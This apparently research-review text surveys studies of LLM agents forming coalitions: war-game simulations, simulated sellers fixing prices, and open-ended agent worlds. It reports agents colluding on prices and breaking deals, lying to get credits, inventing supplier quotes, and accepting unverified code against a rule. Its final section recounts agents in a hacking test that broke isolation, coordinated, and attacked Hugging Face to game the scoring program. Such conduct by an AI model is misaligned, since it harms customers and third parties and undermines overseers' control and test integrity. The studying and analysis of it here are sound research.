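*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) examines what happens when an alliance's strongest member threatens a weaker one. Eight models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in the dispute over Greenland. In each of five rounds, every agent chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military threats, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave or weaken an alliance.

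The wording of the scenario had a large effect on escalation. In the English-language games, agents escalated in 10.7 per cent of their moves under the basic prompt, 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and 10.9 per cent when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Escalation also varied by model, from 8.4 per cent across conditions for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7 per cent for Kimi K2.6.

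These rates are less certain than they look, because a mock program produced some of the games in place of real models. Adl and Williams therefore treat the Danish and Chinese games as exploratory, but their main analysis includes the English games, at least 12 per cent of which also came from the mock program.

The study's theory predicts that each ally will wait to resist the United States until enough others are willing, because resisting alone is harmful and the harm to each member falls as more join in. The simulation can't test this properly because a single agent plays NATO, so no member apart from Denmark, Canada and the United States can decide for itself whether to join.

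Adl and Williams expected that a disruptive Russia would weaken the alliance and increase escalation. Instead, the escalation rate fell from 22.2 to 16.1 per cent. They suggest that the visible threat encouraged the others to show restraint and appeal to institutions. An overall rate can't show whether the others became more united, because it leaves out who acted against whom. The games record the targets of actions, so mapping who sent threats and offers to whom in each version would be more informative.

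### Scenario or remembered history

A country's name can affect an agent's choices even when the name has no role in the scenario. *Emergent Behaviors from LLM-Agent Simulations* (Mladenic Grobelnik, Zaman and colleagues, 2023) gave agents representing the United States, China, Russia and Germany the same military and economic ratings and no individual goals. The agents preferred to deal with the United States, especially in the early rounds, when little besides its name distinguished it from the others.

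A language model given the real names of the countries in a historical war may recall who allied with whom. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) therefore changed the countries' names and some minor facts in its simulations of the start of the two world wars and a period of ancient Chinese history. In all seven GPT-4 runs of the First World War, Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Serbia with Russia, as in reality.

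The role descriptions make these alliances likely even if the model doesn't recall the history. They cover each country's aims, military strength and old conflicts, such as France's wish to recover territory from Germany. Before acting, each agent also had to list its potential allies and enemies. According to the study, GPT-4 reasoned well from this material, while the weaker models failed to infer that an enemy's enemy could be an ally.

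Hua and colleagues ran two tests to find out whether the models were recalling history or reasoning. In one, they restored the real names and told the agents to repeat history. The scores below show how closely the resulting First World War alliances matched the real ones, with 100 being a perfect match.

| Model | Names changed | Real names and an instruction to repeat history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 97.4 |
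| Claude 2 | 60.7 | 97.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3 | 97.4 |

All three models clearly knew the alliances but did worse with the names changed, so they were not simply reciting them. But the test changed the names and the instruction together, so it can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show why GPT-4 did best with disguised countries. GPT-4 may have reasoned better from the descriptions, or it may have recognised the events of 1914 from the murdered heir to a throne and the chain of alliances.

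In the other test, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples from an invented history in which the war never happened. The simulated war still broke out, which they take as a sign that the model was not relying on memory. This is weak evidence about the alliances, because GPT-3.5 had reproduced few of them before this training. Its original runs included wars between Britain and France and between Serbia and the United States. The test would have been more useful on GPT-4, whose results resembled history.

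Newer simulations also hide countries' names, but the roles they assign can still suggest who will oppose whom. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses six anonymous states with roles modelled on types such as "revisionist" and "status-quo" powers. Simulations that use real names don't always reproduce history. In one series of Chan's games set in ancient China, Yan won most often, although in reality Qin conquered all the other states.

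A better test would change the facts that should matter and see whether the alliances change too. Theories of international relations predict that a state facing a rising power will either balance against it, by building up its own strength or joining others, or bandwagon by siding with it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) uses these two categories to classify the policies that models recommend. Researchers could keep the countries' names and make a different one the strongest in each run. If Britain and France allied against whichever country was strongest, they would be responding to the scenario, but if they allied against Germany even when it was weak, the name would be the more likely cause. Swapping the countries' old grievances would also help separate the effect of the role descriptions.

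*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with teams of American students who played states in simulated crises, including one over Taiwan in late 2025 and one over the Arctic in early 2026. Each team made one economic, one security and one political choice. A model trained before those exercises can't have read what the students chose, so matching their choices would be better evidence than matching the alliances of 1914, which a model may have read about. However, the comparison would still be with students playing diplomats, in a scenario that had already assigned them a country.

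## Simulated sellers who agree on prices

Agents that play sellers usually start with a product, a cost and an instruction to make as much profit as they can, whereas agents that play states start with a country and often with that country's old enemies. If the sellers then keep prices high together, they have formed a coalition against their buyers that was not part of their instructions. Researchers can also calculate what each seller gains by joining and what it gives up by staying loyal, which is rarely possible with parties or states.

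### Why a price agreement pays and why members break it

Suppose two vending machines stand side by side, and each owner buys water at $1.50 a bottle. Every day, 100 customers buy one bottle each from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices match. Prices move in steps of 10 cents. Competition pushes both prices down to $1.60 but no further, because another cut would leave no profit.

| Prices | Daily profit of A | Daily profit of B |
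|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.60 | $5 | $5 |
| Both charge $2.50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charges $2.40, B charges $2.50 | $90 | $0 |

An agreement to charge $2.50 gives each seller $45 more a day, and the customers together pay $90 more. But A can earn $90 instead of $50 by undercutting B. If B never reacts, A makes $900 in ten days, compared with $500 under the agreement. If B drops to $1.60 the next day and both charge that price from then on, A makes $90 on the first day and $5 on each of the other nine, $135 in total. Self-interested sellers will therefore keep to an agreement only if they expect the others to respond to a cut.

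Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated contest run by the testing company Andon Labs. Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one agreement, in which Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 when the agents were buying them at $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller and still earned it 64 cents a drink instead of 65. Sol could have kept this promise by leaving its price alone, whereas some broken promises in Diplomacy may be failed attempts to write a difficult order.

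### Three scenarios without instructions to cooperate

Wu and colleagues' 2024 study was an early attempt to find cooperation among agents that had not been told to cooperate. Besides the number game and the two price-setting firms, it simulated the evacuation of 100 agents from a room with three exits. By round 30, an average of 92 had escaped when nearby agents could talk, 88 when they could not, and 87 when they could talk but had uncooperative role descriptions. These differences are small for five runs per condition. The evacuees had no outsiders to act against, so only the pricing scenario could produce a coalition.

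Without messages, the two firms began to move away from price cutting after about 200 rounds and took until round 400 to settle near 7, halfway between the competitive price and the cartel price of 8. With messages, they agreed on a range of prices within the first 30 rounds and later on an exact price, and their prices rose gradually towards 8. When Wu and colleagues removed the messages after round 400, prices slipped to between 7 and 8. The firms therefore seem to have needed to keep exchanging messages to stay at the cartel price.

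Wu and colleagues argue that because prices rose slowly, the agents were not drawing on knowledge of cartels from their training data. Agents using that knowledge, they reason, would have aimed for the best joint price from the start. But the demand formula was hidden, so even an agent that knew all about cartels would have needed time to find the most profitable price.

The close match with human data applies only to the number game, where the choices of both agents and people had a main peak at 33 and smaller ones around 0, 22, 50 and 66. The evacuation had no real-world data for comparison. For pricing, Wu and colleagues say only that their results agree with earlier research on collusion, so the study does not show that people in the same market would have reached the same prices. Nearly all the runs used one version of GPT-4. When Claude 3 Sonnet played the number game, its choices converged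 after one round of discussion and then spread out again, with some agents picking 33 and others 66.

### High prices without messages

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran a more thorough test of sellers that could not exchange messages. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods and could see both firms' past prices. Each had the role of an assistant helping a user set a price, with long-run profit as its top priority.

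In 21 runs, the opening instructions ended with a warning not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In another 21, they ended with permission to try risky or aggressive experiments and a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first, with profits close to those of a monopolist. Neither version mentions cooperation, so a researcher checking the prompt for instructions to collude would find none.

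The agents wrote plans for their next turn and sometimes included warnings about price wars. To test whether this text mattered, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with one such warning. The agent then set substantially higher prices. These warnings therefore help keep prices up, although two sellers could each write them without coordinating. The researchers later found high prices with GPT-5.2 as well.

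The program around the model can matter as much as the wording. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that read the full price history and set one price each period kept prices high. Other agents read a summary of their own profits and, every 25 periods, chose a probability for each possible price. When these agents played each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

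Coordination without messages also depends on who else is in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with agents running on DeepSeek-R1 models, ten times per condition. They told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and impatient agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
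|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers made high prices harder to sustain, except that pairing a large model with a smaller one had little effect on the price. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one's lead.

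With some models and in some markets, however, five sellers can still raise prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, a 2026 study of firms that choose how much to produce, some of the five firms cut their output, and all five profited from the higher price that followed. Sellers can also divide a market instead of matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers of several products did this without instructions or direct communication.

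### Sellers with a chat channel

In Lech Mazur's *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could talk in a chat channel. In each round, sellers submitted asking prices and buyers submitted bids without seeing each other's. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the ask and the bid, so a seller who asked 40 and a buyer who bid 64 traded at 52.

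The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its total profit and described the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm, with strategy and risk checks handled elsewhere. It compared the messaging channel to WhatsApp and included the option to stay silent, but did not suggest any use for the messages.

Agents on all 13 models used the channel to propose or agree on prices. Typical messages suggested a minimum asking price, such as 110 dollars for the first round, or an order for taking turns to make sales. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored them from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The table shows how often logs from some of the models scored at least 7.

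| Model | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19% |

The highest and lowest scores both belong to models from xAI, so the company that made a model is a poor predictor of its behaviour here. The scores measure attempts to collude as well as agreements. One agent running on Qwen 3 scored 9 for repeatedly asking other sellers to fix prices, whether or not they complied. Comparing prices with those in games without chat would show how much the messages harmed buyers.

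In another condition, Mazur stopped sellers from messaging each other, and some made deals with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4, for example, repeatedly arranged the ask of 40 and bid of 64 described above. A low ask and a high bid help the pair get matched ahead of their rivals, while the midpoint keeps the price acceptable to both. The coalition was now one seller and one buyer, with the other traders left out, so the rules about who could talk to whom helped determine who formed coalitions.

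Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports rapid agreement, in a pricing game among three to eight profit-maximising agents with identical costs. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent's first message warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Agents without any direct channel used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, since competing sellers with the same product and costs may also end up charging the same price.

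### Open agreement, signals and parallel pricing

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classifies a message between sellers as "explicit collusion" if it proposes or accepts specific terms for retail sales and would harm customers or excluded competitors. Agreeing to buy supplies together does not count. "Tacit collusion" covers indirect messages that would lead a reasonable competitor to change its retail strategy.

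Wu and colleagues, by contrast, apply the term to firms that exchange no messages, based on the prices they set. The difference matters when comparing results. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases. In one, three sellers agreed from the start to fix prices. In the other, one seller tried a higher price and the rest followed, step by step. Only the first involves explicit terms, but buyers would pay more in both.

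Two sellers may also charge high prices without responding to each other. Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether sellers punish a price cut in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. The original and the copy used the same random settings, so a difference in the rival's next price was mostly a response to the cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1.

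Even without a cartel, a seller that cares only about its current profit would respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price 29% to 44% as much. Prices that move together in ordinary play are therefore limited evidence of punishment, though Fish and colleagues rely partly on them. Of the nine pricing models that Tran and Yu tested with prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished a cut, lowering its price by an average of 101% of the rival's cut. That result comes from eight sessions, only two of which reached cartel-like prices.

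Qwen3-8B charged well above the competitive price but barely responded when its rival cut prices. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which should change nothing except the currency unit, the model's price moved much closer to the monopoly level. This suggests that the model was reacting to the size of the numbers rather than cooperating with its rival.

Tran and Yu trained copies of a small Qwen model against either a rival that copied the agent's last price or one that undercut it. Pairs of copies from either kind of training could earn nearly the full profits of a cartel. But the agents trained against the copying rival never responded to a price cut, so a cheat would have profited. Some of the agents trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut and made cheating unprofitable, though this happened in four of nine training runs and only large cuts were punished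 effectively. A buyer would see the same high price either way, but only the agents that punished cuts were enforcing an unspoken agreement.

### What keeps an arrangement going

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried to test whether sellers keep cooperating after their reason for doing so disappears, using a GPT-6 model in two simulated markets. But new agents did not price competitively to begin with, so if prices stayed high, the test could not show whether an old agreement had survived or the agents would have priced that way anyway.

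Cahyono therefore switched to pairs of agents that checked each other's code. A rule required them to reject work unless they had seen a complete record of the checks, but that record never fitted into the messages, and accepting the work usually earned a reward. After pairs had begun to break the rule together, Cahyono announced that the rewards had stopped. Depending on the model, both agents still accepted unverified work in 56 to 100 per cent of episodes. Deleting both agents' memories ended this in every case. In this task at least, the agents' memory of past interaction kept the cooperation going. This has not been tested for price agreements.

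### What the role description changes

The agents were firms in the study by Wu and colleagues, assistants to a seller in the one by Fish and colleagues, and execution algorithms in Mazur's. All three roles produced high prices or attempts to fix them, so none is essential. But the markets, models and channels also differed, so these studies can't show whether one role encourages collusion more than another. Mazur's wording could make a difference, because an agent told that another system handles risk checks has less reason to consider whether its conduct is legal. Running the same auction with and without that wording would test this.

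Mazur suggests adding a firm rule to comply with antitrust law but leaves testing it to future work. Other researchers have tried similar instructions, with conflicting results. In Keppo and colleagues' market, two patient agents running on GPT-5-mini charged 57 per cent above the competitive price. When instructed to avoid collusion, they charged 29 per cent below it, close to cost. A seller can compete fairly without giving up nearly all its profit, so the agents seem to have avoided high prices whether or not collusion caused them.

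*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports the opposite effect on a small, seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The competitive price in that market was $1.47, and the monopoly price was about $1.93. The profit score is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
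| The same, with a notice of monitoring | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised their prices but reduced their profits, which looks like confusion about pricing rather than a successful cartel. Telling them they were being monitored lowered prices slightly, but the effect was small compared with the variation in the results. Cahyono also cites a study of quantity-setting firms in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt, but worked when it was enforced.

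Firms may also end up with prompts that encourage coordination without anyone intending it. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program repeatedly revised the agents' instructions to increase profit. The revisions added advice on keeping steady price differences and avoiding ties, and the agents' prices became more stable. By the end, the prompt partly described the coordination that researchers were trying to explain.

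Whether simulated sellers collude can depend on the underlying model, even when the task is the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in its reasoning and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, which did not collude either, and this may have made refusing easier. It also invented price quotes to get better deals from suppliers, so its refusal to join cartels did not reflect a general commitment to honest trading.

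## Open-ended worlds with assigned roles or traits

In open-ended simulations, researchers give each agent a role or a set of personality traits, put it in a world with limited resources and let the program run for days or for thousands of steps. These simulations don't set a single goal like the profit goal in a simulated market, which sellers can serve by agreeing on prices. The rules don't require coalitions, but the rules and role descriptions may still encourage them.

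### Ten roles in five worlds

Emergence AI built Emergence World, ran the main study of it and chose which results to publish. Akkil and colleagues describe each world as having ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Agents die if they run out of energy, and recharging takes credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by describing its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away, steal them, punch each other or set fire to buildings.

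The prompt describes violence and theft as crimes, but it also lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore "influence", one of the four needs agents must maintain.

Each role title comes with a paragraph of instructions. Flora, the resource strategist, is instructed to push for taxes and bounties, lobby other agents before votes, and use credits to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". Anchor, the conflict mediator, is instructed to create conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary. So some agents are instructed to recruit supporters or provoke opponents, although none is instructed to win.

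The table shows how the five worlds turned out over the 15 days.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Many | Few proposals, mostly approved | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes | 0 |
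| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Most votes, about 55% in favour | 15 |

In the Grok world, fighting began within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. All ten agents were dead within four days.

In the Claude world, the agents passed twelve measures on the first day. Akkil and colleagues call this spontaneous, but six of the ten role descriptions call for new laws or proposals. One of the first was a tax on inactive agents from Flora, whose role description includes the idea that the economy should "punish inaction". The agents' willingness to pass each other's proposals is more informative, because the prompt did not require it and even included advice not to vote for everything.

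The researchers gave each world a summary label, but these labels are less reliable than the counts. They labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", which they define as requiring an intact population, even though all its agents had died.

### Many offers, few deals

A vote with 98 per cent support has almost no opposition, so it isn't evidence of a coalition. The agents in the mixed world disagreed much more, but the approval rate doesn't show whether the same agents kept voting together. Akkil and colleagues have released the individual votes, so other researchers could check this.

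Agents could also label their relationships, for example as "collaborator" or "rival". In the Gemini world, they labelled 43 of the 90 possible directed pairs, the most in any world. This count includes both friends and enemies, and an agent could label another without being labelled in return, so a high count is not evidence of alliances either.

Deals over votes are closer to coalitions. Agents in the Grok world explicitly offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. The researchers checked such offers in all five worlds against vote and payment records, and found only two completed vote exchanges and no completed bribes. In one, Flora and Genome in the Grok world each voted for the other's proposal as promised. In the other, an agent in the mixed world received credits for its vote but publicly rejected the deal and returned them. A judge model given only the messages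 would have counted far more political deals than the agents carried out.

The peaceful Claude world had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, agents asked for credits and claimed they had none left when, according to the records, they still had some. Many of these messages repeated the same claim to several agents, so there were only a few separate episodes. They still show that an agent can exploit a group whose members are willing to help each other.

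### How the models behaved in the mixed world

In the mixed world, two agents committed 91 per cent of the recorded violations, which here include threats as well as crimes.

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 |
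| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 |
| Genome | Scientist | Grok | 0 |
| Horizon | Explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 |

Akkil and colleagues compared each model's rate of violations in its own world with its rate here. Grok's rate fell from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent of actions, and Gemini's fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent. Claude's rose from zero to 0.04 per cent, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent. They conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, an effect they call normative drift.

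The comparison has a serious flaw, because each model played all ten roles in its own world but only two or three in the mixed one. In the mixed world, Grok played only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, while Flora and Anchor, who took part in the early fighting in the Grok world, ran on Gemini. Grok's lower rate may therefore be partly due to its less aggressive roles. To separate the effects of model and role, researchers would need to rotate the models through the roles, as Roytburg and Ippolito did in their small social networks.

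Claude's increase in violations comes entirely from Kade, which threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade committed no violations in the Claude world, but it took only 1,826 actions there, compared with 4,122 in the mixed world. At its mixed-world rate, it would have committed 1.3 violations in the Claude world on average, with about a one-in-four chance of committing none, so the counts alone are weak evidence that its behaviour changed. The sequence of events is better evidence, since Kade acted only against the agent that had attacked it, but this looks more like retaliation than adopting a violent norm.

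The two Claude agents in the mixed world also worked together. Lovely published a statistical analysis of the agents' behaviour that built on an earlier article by Kade, and Akkil and colleagues describe the pair as a two-agent research programme. This doesn't show that they chose each other because they ran on the same model. Each agent's prompt included the name of its own model, but the list of residents gave only the others' names, locations and approximate wealth.

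The researchers suggest that crime in the mixed world may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents died, leaving fewer to commit crimes.

### What identical roles can and can't show

Because the roles were the same in every world, they can't by themselves explain why the worlds turned out so differently. Different models can play the same role very differently. Flora proposed a tax in the Claude world and robbed Anchor in the Grok world. In the mixed world, where Flora ran on Gemini, it repeatedly set buildings on fire. The paper puts the number of these fires at 28 in one place and 56 in another.

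But the roles may still have had an effect. If all ten agents had been shopkeepers or nurses, there might have been less fighting in the Grok world and fewer laws in the Claude world. Measuring the effect of the roles would require running the same model with different ones. Comparing Anchor's three violations with Flora's 114 doesn't measure it, because the two agents also had different experiences and took different numbers of actions.

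Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times but published only one run of each, which they considered representative. They report that the general outcome was the same in every repetition, although the exact numbers varied. The largest contrasts, such as constant voting in one world and none in another, are therefore unlikely to be accidental. But without the results of the other runs, readers can't tell how much approval rates, relationships or violations varied by chance, or whether the small changes in Claude's and GPT-5-mini's conduct would recur. The evidence from the mixed world is further limited because the paper reports only one assignment of models to roles.

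The researchers used relatively cheap models and do not present the results as a ranking of the models' developers. For instance, the Grok world, which collapsed quickly, used a version of Grok that doesn't reason before it acts.

### Personality traits in a world with scarce food

*TerraLingua* used a single model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and varied the agents' living conditions instead. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. They started with 50 units of energy, used some at every step and died after at most 100 steps. An agent with enough energy could produce a child. Runs ended after 3,000 steps or when the last agent died.

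In the basic version, called Core, food was scarce and concentrated in a few places. Each agent had seven personality traits, including agreeableness, honesty and dominance, each with a value from −1 to 1. Children inherited their parent's traits with small random changes. Agents could also write texts and leave them on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy, so information could outlast the agent that wrote it.

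The researchers compared Core with seven variants, each run five times. One removed the personality traits, and another deducted ten units of energy for each text. The table shows Core and the other five variants.

| Version | What was different | Average length in steps | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | – | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No Motivation | Only the physical rules in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.33 |
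| Inert | Agents could write texts but not see or use them afterwards | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Long Memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Creative | Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |

Agents still cooperated without the traits. In every version except Inert, they commonly worked together, shared energy and specialised in particular tasks. The texts were also equally complex with and without traits, scoring 0.68 on a combined scale of vocabulary and structure.

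The researchers included honesty and dominance partly to counteract the cooperative habits that models acquire in training. Hostile acts were still rare, which the researchers attribute to the model's training. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the same world on other models. *TerraLingua* varied the traits and kept the model fixed, whereas the study of Emergence World kept the roles fixed and varied the model. Neither study can show how the choice of model and the assigned traits or roles combine to influence behaviour.

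The traits did affect how some groups divided their work. In one group, an agent wrote a guide recommending that agents high in openness explore unknown areas and conscientious agents plan routes. No agent's instructions included this division of labour, but it relied on trait labels the researchers had supplied.

The No Motivation version, which omits the closing remarks about what agents are free to do, is the best test of unprompted cooperation. Its agents wrote fewer than half as many texts as those in Core, but they still cooperated, and their populations lasted almost as long.

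### Shared texts and plentiful food

Cooperation declined most in the Inert version, where agents could not read each other's texts. The judge model recorded only 0.31 instances of altruism per agent, and aggression rose to 0.12 per agent, the highest of any version. Groups also had the least shared memory and division of labour, which suggests that lasting records help agents coordinate. However, populations survived longest in this version, which the researchers think was because agents had less information to process.

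When the judge read the logs of whole communities, it found the most aggression, with a score of 0.33, and the most displays of dominance in Abundance, where food was plentiful. The researchers suggest that agents with enough to eat turned to defending territory. But Abundance also gave agents a longer memory, so the fair comparison is with Long Memory, not Core. When the judge instead read one agent's log at a time, it found the most aggression in Inert, so the ranking also depends on what the judge reads.

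The versions also differed in the number and structure of their communities, which a program identified from the agents' contacts. Inert averaged 16.6 communities per run, while the version that charged for texts had four. In Abundance, 68 per cent of interactions were within communities, compared with about 92 per cent in Core. The researchers conclude that shared texts hold larger groups together and that abundance loosens them.

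Run length could explain part of this, because each network covers a whole run. An average Inert run lasted more than 22 full lifespans, so most of its agents could never have met each other. That alone would produce a sparse network with many communities. An average Abundance run lasted about four lifespans, so many more of its agents were alive at the same time. Comparing periods of equal length would remove this problem.

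Community members were also much more likely than outsiders to read a text written in their community (41 per cent compared with 6 per cent, on average). But the program had used exchanges of texts and encounters between agents to define the communities, so some of this difference follows from the definition.

### Attempts to govern

Some *TerraLingua* agents tried to set rules for others. Late in one run, an agent wrote a text ordering every agent to report to a certain cell and threatening those who refused. Others responded with manifestos for independence and free collaboration, and a later text threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. The first and last of these texts were 187 steps apart, so every agent alive at the start of the dispute had died by the end, and the dispute had passed to later generations through the texts.

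The texts are evidence that agents took rival positions, but not that they formed rival coalitions. To show that coalitions formed, researchers would need to find out which agents obeyed the commands, which resisted, and whether those on each side helped one another. In this version, agents could write threats without using any energy and did not have to carry them out.

In another run, agents developed an energy-sharing scheme over many texts, from early offers of collaboration to a formal protocol and a master plan. This is a better candidate for a coalition because sharing energy reduces the giver's chances of survival. The next step would be to compare the plan with the record of gifts and check whether members gave less to outsiders.

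### Separate blocs or one large network

Two further studies looked at how ties form over many rounds of conversation. The first, *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025), had 30 GPT-4o mini agents discuss climate change for 15 rounds. The agents started with no ties, and in each round they took three actions, such as posting, commenting or sending a private message.

Every tie had a strength between 0 and 1. If one agent contacted another, the program updated the tie using a score for the quality of the contact:

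new strength = old strength + (1 − old strength) × (quality − minimum quality)

If the minimum quality were 0.2, a contact with a quality of 0.8 would raise a tie of 0.5 to 0.8. The program also limited how much a tie could grow in one round. It left the tie unchanged if the contact's quality was below the minimum, and weakened it if there was no contact. In another version, a language model read the messages and scored the quality of the contact.

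Nearly all the agents ended up in one connected network with no clearly separate blocs, and its modularity was on average lower than in real social networks. Such a network can arise because everyone talks to everyone or because a few popular agents connect the rest. Schneider and colleagues report how many ties a typical agent had but did not test whether the network would stay connected without its most popular members.

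The set-up also made blocs unlikely. Agents earned points for contacting others, replying to messages and receiving friendly ones. In some runs, they also received tips from a "coach" instructed to encourage a variety of partners. Ties could not be negative, so two camps that disliked each other would have appeared only as agents with weak ties or none.

The second study, on agents for network services, found more clustering. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, two agents who shared a contact were more likely to form a new tie than in shuffled networks, and more likely still if they shared two. The shuffled networks kept each agent's number of ties the same, so a few popular agents alone can't explain this result.

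These clusters look like blocs, but they partly followed the teams named in the agents' profiles, and the researchers had set some of the initial relationships. A run with random initial relationships and no team names would show whether agents still formed separate groups.

Larger teams had weaker ties, with correlations between about −0.7 and −0.9 in most of the nine runs. Chen and colleagues compare this to human organisations, which often become less close-knit as they grow. Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern, because an agent that acts once a round for 150 rounds has about 37 actions for each of four teammates but only ten for each of fifteen. The measure of tie strength, like the study's measure of reciprocity, counts hostile ties, so a team that quarrels constantly could appear close-knit.

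### Agents that put the group before their own task

The strongest example of agents supporting a group comes from an accident rather than a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each with its own task and supposed to be isolated from the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

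The agents had no group names, and their tasks gave them no reason to expect to meet. But many had received impossible tasks and shared an interest in finding a general way to deceive the scoring program. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams. A few agents were especially influential, including one that became a central organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

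Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test but would give the others useful information. METR saw a number of cases in which such an experiment crashed or ended the agent's run. This behaviour is closer to a coalition in the strong sense than a friendly message or a small gift of energy is, because the agents acted together against outsiders and some gave something up to do so.

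It is less clear how much they gave up. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One recruiter argued that the agent had no score left to lose, while its experiment would help hundreds of others. If an agent believed this, taking part was not much of a sacrifice. The evidence of loyalty would be stronger if agents with a good chance of passing had taken the same risk.

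Sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University suggests three explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). The agents may have given in to repeated requests because their training made them agreeable. They may have copied examples of solidarity from human writing, or learned to help a group in training that rewarded several agents for a shared result. A LessWrong post, *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent*, argues for the last explanation because training an agent only to maximise its own score should discourage it from giving that score up. All three remain hypotheses. Researchers could test the first by asking agents to make the same sacrifice once, without pressure, and comparing how many agreed.

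Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. A LessWrong discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes the report's account of one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to participate.

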